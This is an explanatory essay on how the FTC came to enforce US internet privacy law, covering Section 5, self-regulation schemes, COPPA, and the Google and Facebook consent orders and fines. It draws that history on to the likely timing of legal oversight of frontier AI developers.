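# How late US internet privacy enforcement came, and what that predicts for the timing of AI oversight

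## The Federal Trade Commission and its powers over internet companies

Internet privacy law in the United States developed slowly and piecemeal. Websites began collecting personal data on a large scale in the mid-1990s, and for years companies were limited mainly by their own promises about how they would use it. Enforcement with penalties came later, through settlements with individual companies, state laws requiring firms to disclose data breaches, and eventually state privacy statutes. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law.

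Oversight of artificial intelligence may also arrive late. Governments and companies already know of serious risks from advanced AI, but many of the limits on companies building it in the United States are still policies those companies wrote themselves. Binding oversight would mean legal duties that a government can enforce with a penalty or by stopping a release.

US internet privacy enforcement was late measured from when people knew about the problem. The harm in the meantime was real, but most of it was spread in small amounts over many people, and a regulator that acted years afterwards could still change what companies did next. With AI, the worry is a catastrophic lapse, a failure of control or safeguards that does very large and irreversible harm. Whether an AI law is in time therefore depends on whether it passes before such a lapse, rather than on how many years have passed since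 the risk became known. For predicting that, the important facts in the privacy record are how long the delay lasted and what kind of event ended it. Both depended heavily on the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which did most of the federal enforcing.

### Why a consumer protection agency polices privacy

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency protects competition and consumers. It has five seats for commissioners, but only two were filled in May 2026, according to *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026). Under the 1914 law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026, when it upheld, by six votes to three, President Trump's firing of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause, according to *Supreme Court cements Trump's power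 over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026). A president who wants the agency to be stricter or more lenient with an industry can now replace commissioners who disagree.

The agency's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938; the original text covered only unfair competition. Section 5 covers almost the whole economy. Govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists the exceptions: banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, common carriers (such as telephone companies), airlines and some meat and livestock businesses. Search engines, social networks, app makers and data brokers are not on the list, so the FTC already had jurisdiction over such businesses when commerce moved online.

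No other federal body had a better claim to enforce privacy online. The European Union requires each member state to set up an independent data protection authority, and Canada has a Privacy Commissioner. The United States instead has separate statutes for particular sectors and kinds of data, enforced by several agencies and the state attorneys general. *Governing Information Privacy* (Qing, 2022) describes how the FTC, which had enforced some of those statutes since the 1970s, used Section 5 to fill the gaps between them once companies began doing business online. Companies challenged this in court with mixed results. One federal appeals court rejected the hotel company Wyndham's argument that the FTC had no authority over data security, but another threw out an FTC order against the laboratory LabMD as too vague.

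### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 gives the FTC two separate grounds for a privacy case. Deception covers misleading claims and misleading silence. In a policy statement of October 1983 the FTC (1983) set out what it must show:

- a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

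The agency does not have to prove that a claim fooled anyone. It presumes that an express claim is material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers do not care about. This presumption helps the agency in privacy cases, because a privacy policy consists largely of express claims.

For example, the software company Avast told customers that its browser extensions and antivirus software would protect their privacy by blocking cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The FTC alleged in a 2024 complaint that Avast was itself tracking customers' browsing and selling the data to more than 100 other companies.

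The FTC's authority over deceptive practices is less effective against a company that promises little. An omission can also be deceptive, but the FTC may then need evidence of what consumers expected.

Unfairness requires no promise at all. Since August 1994 the statute has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it passes all three parts of a test:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
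2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Congress took this test almost unchanged from a letter that the commissioners sent to two senators in December 1980. The FTC explained there that substantial injury usually means lost money, though health and safety risks can qualify. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not. A small harm to many people can be enough, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. Under the third part, the agency also weighs the burdens of its own remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

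The 2024 case against Mobilewalla, a data broker, shows how the FTC applies the unfairness test. Mobilewalla gathered location data from the automated auctions in which advertisers bid to show ads on people's phones, and the FTC alleged that it sold the data without checking that anyone had consented. Mobilewalla had no dealings with these people, so it had made them no promise to break. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, argued in a separate opinion that precise location records expose people's most private affairs, that people could not avoid a practice they knew so little about, and that data stripped of identities would still be valuable to advertisers. But he dissented from the charges that treated sorting people into sensitive categories, or keeping their data indefinitely, as unfair in itself. Commissioners who accept the same test can disagree considerably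 about which practices it covers, and Freeman and Bowling note that Republican commissioners tend to use it more sparingly.

Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" harm, so the FTC can act before anyone has been hurt. The wording of the statute therefore cannot by itself explain why privacy enforcement came late. But the exclusion of speculative harm makes early action harder, probably most of all in a case about a kind of accident that has never happened.

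### From investigation to consent order

FTC investigations are generally not public. In consumer cases the agency usually uses a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony and written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). News reports often call these demands subpoenas, but a subpoena is a separate tool that the agency's competition lawyers use. A company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

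If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may contest it before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then before the full Commission, then in a federal court of appeals. In most privacy cases, the company instead settles by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts a binding order without admitting liability and gives up its right to court review. The Commission puts the proposed order out for public comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. An order can last 20 years, as does the one the FTC finalised against General Motors in January 2026 over the sale of drivers' location data.

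The order matters more than the complaint because Section 5 declares unfair and deceptive practices unlawful but attaches no fine to a first violation. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also closed one court route to refunds. Fines start once a company violates a final order. The statute sets them at up to $10,000 per violation, a figure the agency adjusts for inflation, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. At the base figure, one continuing violation would cost at most $3.65 million over a year, which is very little for a large internet company. The size of a penalty therefore depends on how many separate violations the government can establish and whether the company prefers to settle.

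The FTC can fine a company for a first violation if the company knowingly broke a formal FTC rule or violated certain statutes, including the children's online privacy law. It can also fine a company for a practice that it condemned in an earlier case against someone else, provided that the company knew of the decision. But in 1994 Congress excluded consent orders from that provision, so only decisions that the agency won in contested proceedings count. Since most privacy cases end in settlement, the privacy settlements put other companies on notice without exposing them to fines. Qing compares the accumulated settlements to court precedents, and lawyers read them that way, but a company that ignores them still risks, in most cases, only an order against it.

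### Why the agency rarely writes general rules

A formal rule would close much of this gap because it binds every company in an industry at once. The FTC could once write one quickly. In January 1964, it proposed health warnings for cigarettes seven days after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and it issued the final rule that July. Congress then replaced the rule with a milder labelling law. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, traces these events in detail.

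Since 1975 the FTC has had to use a slower procedure for rules on unfair or deceptive practices than most federal agencies, which can publish a proposal, take written comments and issue a final rule. Under Section 18 of the FTC Act the Commission must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, define it "with specificity", and hold hearings at which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. Opponents can contest each step, and Qing concludes that these limits make it nearly impossible for the agency to issue privacy rules on its own authority.

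The proposal that did the most damage came in February 1978, when the commissioners voted unanimously to open a rulemaking on television advertising to children. They proposed to:

- ban all advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand what an advertisement is for;
- ban advertising to older children of the foods worst for their teeth;
- make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for balancing health messages.

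Three advocacy groups had petitioned for action, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported it. The *Washington Post*, which usually supported an active FTC, wrote that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny". The proceeding drew more than 60,000 pages of comments and produced over 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts.

Congress reacted with unusual force, according to Beales (2004) in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*. In 1980 it let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly shut the FTC down, and barred it from basing any rule in that proceeding, or a substantially similar one, on unfairness. The commissioners closed the proceeding in 1981, and more than a decade passed before Congress reauthorised the agency. Beales puts more blame on a proposal that the public saw as gross overreach than on industry lobbying. When he wrote this, he was the FTC's consumer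 protection director and was arguing against new limits on food advertising, so he had a reason to read the episode that way, though the *Post* editorial supports him.

The three-part unfairness test also came out of this fight. In the 1960s and 1970s the FTC had asked whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy or was unethical. The commissioners wrote their 1980 letter while senators were considering whether to abolish the unfairness power. The letter dropped the ethical criterion and put consumer injury first. The 1994 law went further and barred the FTC from basing a finding mainly on public policy.

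The 1980 ban covers only children's advertising, so it does not stop the FTC from writing a privacy rule. The slow procedure and the memory of the shutdown are more likely obstacles. The FTC has issued rules when Congress asked for them and allowed the ordinary procedure, as with its 1999 rule on children's online privacy. Congress gave no such instruction for privacy in general, and the FTC made policy one settlement at a time. This method delays enforcement because the agency must find a company that has already done something wrong, and it can fine that company only if it does wrong again.

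### Frontier developers

No exception in Section 5 covers frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. A developer that misleads customers about its safety practices can be liable for deception, and a product that exposes people to serious harm they cannot avoid could meet the unfairness test. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). However, Ferguson has told the Senate that the FTC will not act as a "general AI regulator" unless Congress authorises it to.

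## Notice and choice, and the self-regulation built on it

The FTC had no quick way to write privacy rules, so it spent the late 1990s asking internet companies to regulate themselves. Under the standard that emerged, called notice and choice, a company may use personal data as it likes if it discloses the practice and offers some way to decline.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) dates the approach to the mid-1990s, when US policymakers had to decide whether to regulate data practices directly or leave privacy to the new online businesses. They chose a compromise in which companies would publish privacy policies, mostly voluntarily, and the FTC would act against false ones. If that failed, the government could still regulate.

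### What notice and choice left out

Notice and choice are the first two items on an older list, the fair information practices. The list goes back to a 1973 report by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe developed it over the following decades. In a report to Congress, the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the agency set out four practices:

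- **Notice:** a company tells people what it collects and how it uses the data before it collects anything.
- **Choice:** people can decide whether the company may use their data for anything beyond the original purpose.
- **Access:** people can see the data a company holds about them and contest errors.
- **Security:** the company takes reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and safe from unauthorised use.

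The FTC added that any scheme also needs enforcement, meaning some penalty for companies that break the other four.

Unlike security, notice and choice help only people who read a privacy policy, understand it and act on it, and in 2000 FTC staff found many policies that made this difficult. One site promised not to disclose personal information "as a general rule", then listed business partners, sponsors and others who might receive it. Other sites said they would share data only with the customer's consent, but treated handing over the data as consent or relied on a pre-ticked box at the end of a registration form. Rosch (2012) wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* that consumers' only choice had traditionally been to take it or leave it.

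The FTC recommended all four practices but could not require any of them from most companies. Access was the hardest to define. An advisory committee of 40 company representatives, security experts and consumer advocates proposed four options but could not agree on one. The options ranged from showing people everything a site held on them, including its guesses about them, to showing only the records it used for important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Notice and choice were easier to define, so in 2000 the FTC also counted the sites that offered those two, whether or not they offered the others.

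### Three reports and a reversal

In March 1998, 40 FTC employees spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 websites for privacy statements. In a group of 674 sites that the FTC said represented US commercial sites in general, 92% collected personal data, 14% gave any privacy notice (the best-known result), and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. In June, the commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report. They asked Congress for a law to protect children and put off a decision about adults.

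Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write privacy guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported. In July the FTC's chairman, Pitofsky (1998), testified in *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* that the government would need new authority if industry could not show broad and effective programmes by the end of the year. He also presented a model law that would bind all consumer-oriented commercial sites to the four practices. It included a safe harbor, under which companies that followed government-approved industry guidelines would count as complying.

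The deadline passed without a law, and in July 1999 the commissioners voted 3–1 for a staff report that gave industry more time. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) relied on new industry-funded surveys by Georgetown University professor Mary Culnan and concluded that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". Commissioner Sheila Anthony dissented on that point, calling progress far too slow. Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for the report but complained that it gave companies too little credit.

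| Survey | Sites | Any privacy statement | Privacy policy | All four practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 commercial sites of all sizes | 14% | 2% | not measured |
| Culnan, 1999 | 361 from the 7,500 busiest servers | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 with at least 39,000 visitors a month | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| FTC, 1998 | 111 most popular | 71% | 44% | not measured |
| Culnan, 1999 | 100 busiest | 93% | 81% | 22% |
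| FTC, 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest | 100% | 97% | 42% |

The jump from 14% to 66% in one year overstates the change, because the 1998 sample came from a list of more than 225,000 commercial sites, while Culnan took hers from the busiest ones. The rows for the most popular sites show the trend better, and it was still clearly upward.

In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would make all four practices compulsory and let an agency write detailed rules by the ordinary, quicker procedure. The majority's main evidence was the 20% figure, which covers sites that collected identifying data. Staff had scored those sites generously, giving credit for access if a site let customers update an email address and for security if it made a single statement about it. A stricter test for access would have cut the figure to 11%.

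Swindle objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the FTC had compared its 20% figure with a 10% figure from 1999 that was based on an easier test. On that test, the 2000 figure was 25%, and the figure for the busiest sites had risen from 22% to 57%. Both sides had a point, since the practices were spreading fast among large companies but were still missing from most others. Neither side knew what companies did with the data, because FTC staff had checked only what the sites stated.

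Commissioner Thomas Leary also dissented, but only in part. In a statement published as *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he supported a law that would cover offline as well as online businesses and, in most cases, require only clear notice. Four of the five commissioners therefore favoured some federal privacy law in May 2000.

Congress did not pass the privacy law the FTC had requested, and the next chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, said that "we need more law enforcement, not more laws", though he was speaking for himself that October and not for the Commission. He promised 50% more resources for privacy, a national do-not-call list for telemarketing, and systematic checks that companies followed their privacy policies. He cited a rise in privacy notices from 2%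 to 62% of sites in two years as evidence of industry's progress, but this again compared sites of all sizes with busy ones. By March 2012 the FTC was supporting general privacy legislation again, over Rosch's dissent.

### How the industry schemes worked

The most developed schemes sold privacy seals. A company paid a fee, followed a code, accepted monitoring and displayed a badge on its site. A business consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, launched TRUSTe in June 1997. TRUSTe planted traceable entries in members' databases to check whether they honoured removal requests, and it could send auditors and refer complaints to the FTC. The Council of Better Business Bureaus started a rival, BBBOnLine, in March 1999, and charged $150 to $3,000 a year depending on sales. TRUSTe grew from about 500 sites to more than 1,200 in under a year. But in 2000 the FTC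 found seals on only 8% of its random sample and 45% of the busiest sites.

Three other groups mattered:

- The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies and trade associations, published guidelines in June 1998, the month of the FTC's first report. Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, had created it. The seal programmes borrowed its guidelines, but the alliance did not monitor its own members or penalise them.
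- The Individual Reference Services Group represented 14 companies, among them LexisNexis and the three big credit bureaus, that sold information for identifying or locating people. It announced itself at an FTC workshop in June 1997. Members agreed to limit sales of non-public information and to undergo a yearly review. That December the FTC advised Congress to let the group prove itself, although its principles gave people no way to check the public records that members held on them.
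- The Network Advertising Initiative began with 12 companies that placed ads across many websites and tracked visitors between them. They too announced their plans at an FTC workshop, in November 1999. Their main protection was the opt-out cookie, which records a person's refusal. Anyone who cleared their cookies erased the refusal as well.

When the FTC reported to Congress on these advertising networks in July 2000, Swindle (2000) dissented again and asked why the agency would not first give such promising developments a chance.

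### The case for waiting

The argument for delay was serious, and the FTC accepted it until 2000. Online sales in the United States tripled from about $3 billion in 1997 to $9 billion in 1998. *Testimony of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (1999) cited a study that put the whole internet economy at $301 billion and 1.2 million jobs, although Cisco, which sold network equipment, had backed the study. A clumsy rule could have slowed this growth, and small firms would have found it hardest to comply. Swindle thought a general law might drive some of them offline and strengthen the largest companies.

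The technology was also changing faster than Congress could write laws. The FTC's 1998 survey counted the forms that people filled in and did not look for tracking by cookies, so a law based on that evidence might have targeted the wrong practice. To deal with this, the FTC proposed a general statute that left the details to an agency. Swindle objected that Congress would be passing a law without knowing what it required.

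It was also unclear what a good rule would contain. Giving people access to their files can harm privacy if a company shows a file to an impostor. Requiring companies to offer a choice about data sharing can be unfair, as Leary illustrated with supermarket discount cards. If shoppers could refuse to share their data and still get the discount, the shoppers who did share would be subsidizing them. Swindle also doubted that a broad limit on selling personal data would survive a free speech challenge, since courts treat such sales as a form of commercial speech.

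The first federal attempts gave the sceptics some evidence. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial companies to send customers privacy notices, and Muris described the result as "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He wanted to study how that requirement had worked before repeating it.

IBM, Microsoft and Disney had said they would not advertise on sites without proper privacy policies, which put pressure on smaller sites that no trade association could reach. Engineers were developing P3P, a standard that would let a browser read a site's policy and compare it with the user's preferences. Polls showed great public concern about privacy, but Leary pointed out that people's buying habits did not always match what they told pollsters.

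Leary also made the best argument against his own side. Someone who regrets buying a bad product loses at most its price, he wrote, but personal data that has spread "cannot be retrieved". He thought this justified passing a law on notice rather than waiting for the market to produce clear notices. His reasoning applies more strongly to harms that are both irreversible and larger.

### What became of the schemes

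Waiting makes sense if conditions improve in the meantime. Gellman and Dixon (2011) argue in *Many Failures*, a history written for the consumer research group World Privacy Forum, that conditions mostly did not improve. In their account, industry built self-regulatory schemes quickly when the FTC or Congress seemed likely to act and let them decay when the threat passed.

The dates mostly support them. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included IBM, Ford and AT&T, appeared in June 2000, a month after the FTC asked for a law. It announced a $30–40 million advertising campaign and had handed its work to others by mid-2002. The Online Privacy Alliance shows little activity after 2001. The Individual Reference Services Group closed in September 2001, and its lawyer explained that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated the information its members sold. Gellman and Dixon note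 that these companies were not financial institutions, which the act covered, and that the act had been law for almost two years by then.

By 2003, the Network Advertising Initiative had two full members left. Its principles called for audits, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that any took place. In 2008, when the FTC took a new interest in targeted advertising, the group issued new principles and membership rose.

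The group's decline was probably due in part to the failure of many internet companies in 2001 and 2002, when advertising networks had less money for everything. That does not explain its revival, because online advertising had been growing again for several years before the group recovered in 2008. BBBOnLine fits the pattern less well, since it kept accepting applicants until 2007. Gellman and Dixon left TRUSTe out of their main review because it had changed so much, including becoming a for-profit company in 2008. Its survival does little to support the case for self-regulation, since a 2006 analysis they cite rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites.

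P3P also disappointed. A 2010 study found widespread errors in how websites used it, and many sites misstated their practices.

The threat of legislation got results while it lasted. Nearly all popular sites had a privacy policy by 2000, although Congress had not required one for adults. But the FTC let its 1998 deadline pass, Congress ignored the agency's 2000 request for legislation, and Muris dropped that request in 2001, so companies had steadily less reason to believe the threat. Gellman and Dixon argue in the conclusion to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* that the agency leaned towards self-regulation because it could not easily write privacy rules and so had no alternative to offer. They add that a company outside a self-regulatory scheme could profit at the expense of those inside it. If the same pattern holds for AI, frontier developers' voluntary commitments will be firmest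 while a law looks likely.

In 2009 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the FTC that self-regulation had generally not succeeded (CDT 2009). It quoted a warning from Jon Leibowitz, by then the FTC's chairman, that industry risked "a far greater response from government". Pitofsky had said much the same eleven years earlier. Amos and colleagues later analysed more than a million privacy policies from over two decades. They found that the policies had doubled in length and become harder to read, and that they consistently failed to mention common tracking technologies. Participation in self-regulatory schemes had grown among advertising companies but stagnated among websites.

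### Pressure from Europe

The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995, which took effect in 1998. It required every member state to pass a comprehensive privacy law with opt-out rights, special protection for sensitive data such as medical history, and a specialised regulator. It also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. American companies that handled European data therefore stood to lose if US privacy rules stayed as they were.

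The US government responded with another voluntary scheme. Under the Safe Harbor Framework of 2000, a company could receive European data if it certified to the Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC could treat a false certification as deception, and Muris promised in 2001 to give such complaints priority. Gellman and Dixon cite three studies that found that many, and perhaps most, of the companies claiming to take part did not meet the requirements. They attribute the scheme outlasting most others largely to the government's role in it. The EU's highest court struck down the framework in 2015. European pressure had won some protection on paper for Europeans' data, but it had not led to a general privacy law for Americans.

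### The children's privacy law

One binding rule does not fit this history of delay. President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act on October 21, 1998, four months after the FTC asked for it. Most American adults had never bought anything online. No disaster had prompted the law. It applies to sites aimed at children under 13 and to sites that knowingly collect data from them, and such sites must:

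- tell parents what they collect;
- get verifiable consent from a parent first, with a few exceptions;
- let parents see the data and stop further use of it;
- ask for no more information than a game, prize offer or other activity reasonably needs;
- keep the data secure.

The law is evidence against the idea that Congress regulates technology only after a catastrophe. Several things made it easier to pass than a general privacy law. The FTC had just found, in a 1998 survey of 212 children's sites, that 89% collected personal data from children and 1% got a parent's permission first. The commissioners were unanimous. Adults could hardly argue that children should read the policies and choose for themselves. In a 1997 survey, 97% of parents whose children used the internet thought that sites should not sell children's data. The law affected a small part of the industry and offered it a safe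 harbor for approved guidelines. Congress also attached it to a large spending bill, so it did not have to pass on its own.

The law came quickly but was not strong. The FTC's rule took effect in April 2000, and the fines in three of the first cases, in 2001, were $30,000 to $35,000 each. One lawyer estimated that compliance would cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and Swindle cited press reports that some small sites had stopped serving children. For children over 12, the FTC had asked Congress to require sites to notify parents and let them remove the data. Congress left that out, so a 13-year-old had the same protection as an adult, usually only what the website had promised.

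## How consent decrees held companies to their privacy promises

In the late 1990s most websites could publish a weak privacy policy, or none at all, without breaking any law. Breaking a published policy was another matter, because a false claim to customers is deception under Section 5. The FTC built most of its privacy enforcement on this difference, in four steps:

1. A company tells the public how it will treat personal data, for example in a privacy policy or on a settings page.
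2. The company does something else, and the FTC charges it with deception.
3. The company settles by signing a consent order. It usually pays nothing, but it accepts duties that go beyond its original promise, such as running a privacy programme and paying for regular outside assessments, often for 20 years.
4. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court to fine it for each violation.

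Customers could rarely enforce the promises themselves. Section 5 gives them no right to sue, and judges rejected contract claims against Northwest Airlines. One judge reasoned that broad statements of company policy do not generally create a contract. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) concludes that without the FTC, the American approach to privacy would have lost nearly all its legitimacy.

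Solove and Hartzog also explain why companies settled. Most first cases carried no risk of a fine, so fighting in court cost more than it could save, and judges tended to defer to the FTC's reading of its own statute. The FTC also picked cases it expected to win. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring the commissioners a close case on data security.

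### GeoCities, Eli Lilly and Microsoft

GeoCities hosted free personal home pages and had more than 2 million members. Its registration form asked for "optional" details, including income, education and marital status, and the company said it would not release them without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities passed the details to outside marketers, who used them to target members. It also alleged that GeoCities claimed to run a children's club when outsiders ran it and collected the children's data.

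GeoCities settled the FTC's first internet privacy case in August 1998, a month after Pitofsky had given industry until the end of the year to regulate itself. The company paid no fine, but it had to post a clear privacy notice, let members have their data deleted, ask marketers who had the data to delete it too, and get a parent's consent before collecting data from children aged 12 and under. The order gave GeoCities' members several protections that the FTC could not require other sites to provide. Swindle voted for it, but said in a statement that he would not necessarily support imposing the same terms on other companies through legislation or regulation.

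The next case involved Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac and ran an email service that reminded people to take their medication. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in a single message that accidentally showed all 669 subscribers' addresses to one another. The employee had never worked with the kind of program used to send it, and nobody tested the program first. Lilly had claimed in its privacy policies that it took appropriate steps to keep such information confidential. The FTC argued that this claim was deceptive because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee. The agency thus used a fairly general promise to enforce a duty of reasonable care.

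Lilly settled with the FTC in January 2002. It had to put named staff in charge of security, identify foreseeable risks, review its security programme in writing every year and adjust it after each review. The order lasts 20 years, according to ClickZ's *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had petitioned the FTC to investigate, also wanted a fine and damages for the subscribers. The legal newsletter E-TIPS (2002) reported that Lilly later paid a group of states $160,000 over the same email, which works out to about $240 per exposed address.

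Microsoft settled with the FTC in August 2002 over its Passport service, although there was no known intrusion. Passport let people sign in to many websites with one password, and a companion service, Passport Wallet, stored their credit card numbers. Microsoft advertised "powerful online security". A coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had complained to the FTC in July 2001. The FTC alleged that Microsoft's security was not as good as claimed, that purchases through Wallet were mostly no safer than other purchases, and that Passport kept a sign-in history that Microsoft had not disclosed. Microsoft had to run a security programme and have an independent professional certify it every two years. The Associated Press reported that oversight would last two decades (*Microsoft settles privacy complaint with U.S. over 'Passport' Internet service*,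 2002).

"Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," Muris said when he announced the case. The case is good evidence that the FTC could act before anyone was hurt. To do so, it needed a specific public claim that it could compare with the facts, and outsiders who had looked at the product closely enough to complain.

### Google Buzz and the first Facebook order

In early 2010 Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google enrolled some users in parts of Buzz even after they declined by clicking "Nah, go to my inbox". It also alleged that Google did not adequately tell users who accepted that Buzz would by default publicly show whom they emailed most. Thousands of people complained, some because the contacts on display included ex-spouses, patients or competitors. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using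 personal information for a new purpose.

Google agreed to settle in March 2011, after another EPIC complaint. For the first time, the FTC required a company to run a comprehensive privacy programme, covering how it uses data as well as how it secures it. Google also had to get users' consent before sharing their data in ways that broke earlier promises, and pay for independent audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC made the order final that October. It adopted none of the further safeguards that EPIC and others had requested during the public comment period, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011).

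Facebook's settlement followed in November 2011. The FTC listed a series of broken promises:

- Facebook let users limit their information to "Friends Only", but apps that their friends used could still get it.
- Facebook said that apps would receive only the data they needed, when they could reach nearly everything.
- Facebook promised not to share personal information with advertisers, and did.
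- In December 2009 it made some information public, such as lists of friends, that users may have set as private.
- It kept photos and videos accessible after users had deleted their accounts.

Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get express consent before overriding users' settings, run a privacy programme and hire outside auditors every two years for 20 years. These terms were much the same as Google's. The commissioners made the order final in August 2012 by a vote of 3–1, with one not taking part. According to the FTC, Commissioner Rosch dissented partly because Facebook expressly denied liability, which he thought left doubt about whether the settlement was in the public interest, and partly because he feared the order might not cover every claim made on Facebook's platform.

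### The fines for breaking an order

Google broke its order almost at once. It told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookies because Safari blocked them by default. The FTC (2012) charged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google used an exception in Safari's settings to place the cookies anyway. It also charged that Google had cited its membership in the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data. In this way the FTC could enforce a promise to follow an industry code.

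Google agreed in August 2012 to pay $22.5 million and disable the cookies, ten months after the Buzz order became final. Rosch dissented again because the settlement let Google deny liability. The FTC announced that November that a federal court had approved the penalty, the largest the agency had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders. Google's revenue the year before had been $37.9 billion, or about $22.5 million every five hours. But the fine probably exceeded what Google gained from the violation. Rohit Chopra, a later commissioner, put it at more than five times the gain.

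Facebook's fine came from a much larger failure. In March 2018 the press reported that a personality quiz on Facebook had passed the data of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The advocacy group Free Press put the number at up to 87 million in *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*. Most of them could have been affected without taking the quiz, because Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, a practice the FTC had cited in its first complaint.

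The FTC opened an investigation and found further violations of the 2012 order. It alleged that Facebook:

- kept sharing friends' data with apps while offering privacy tools that did not mention this;
- did not check developers before giving them access, and enforced its rules against them according to how much money they brought in;
- misled tens of millions of users about whether facial recognition was switched on.

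The FTC also brought a new deception charge, alleging that Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security without disclosing that it also used them for advertising.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty worldwide, and accepted a new 20-year order. Its board had to set up an independent privacy committee, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new product, report within 30 days any incident affecting 500 or more users, and stop using phone numbers collected for security for advertising. The law firm Kelley Drye (2019) called it the Federal Trade Commission's most prescriptive privacy and data security agreement.

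### The dissents in the Facebook vote

The three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against it. They disagreed about whether the FTC should have changed how Facebook makes money.

Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook broke its order because its advertising business rewarded it for collecting as much data as possible, and that the new order let it carry on. The new order required Facebook to document a new product's risks and its plans to reduce them, but set no limit on acceptable risk. He compared this to asking carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts and then letting them decide whether to install them. But he accepted that some specific rules, such as the one on phone numbers, were meaningful.

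Chopra also objected to the legal protection that Facebook received. The settlement released the company from claims over its violations of the 2012 order and from all other Section 5 consumer protection claims that the FTC knew of before June 12, 2019 (Consumer Federation of America, 2019). It also released Facebook's officers and directors, although FTC orders bind them personally. The majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg. Slaughter said the investigation did not justify the release, and she doubted that the order would discipline the company. She noted that Facebook's annual revenue had grown from $5 billion to more than $55 billion during the alleged violations. She would have taken the company to court. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

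The majority replied that the settlement was far better than anything the FTC could expect to win "at the end of litigation years from now" (quoted in a Los Angeles Times column, 2019, that sided with the dissenters). *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) stressed that the protections would take effect immediately. Chopra answered that a trial would have been risky for Facebook too.

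The majority had the better argument about the size of the penalty. The government had never won anything close to $5 billion in a privacy case, and courts setting a penalty consider the harm done and the company's gain as well as the number of violations. A court that counted every user could in theory have gone much higher, since the legal maximum was $42,530 per violation and Chopra wrote that millions of Americans had relied on the misleading settings. At that rate, $5 billion covers about 118,000 violations. Chopra's criticism about the company's future conduct is harder to answer, because nothing in the order stopped Facebook from collecting as much data as before, provided that it described the collection honestly and completed the reviews.

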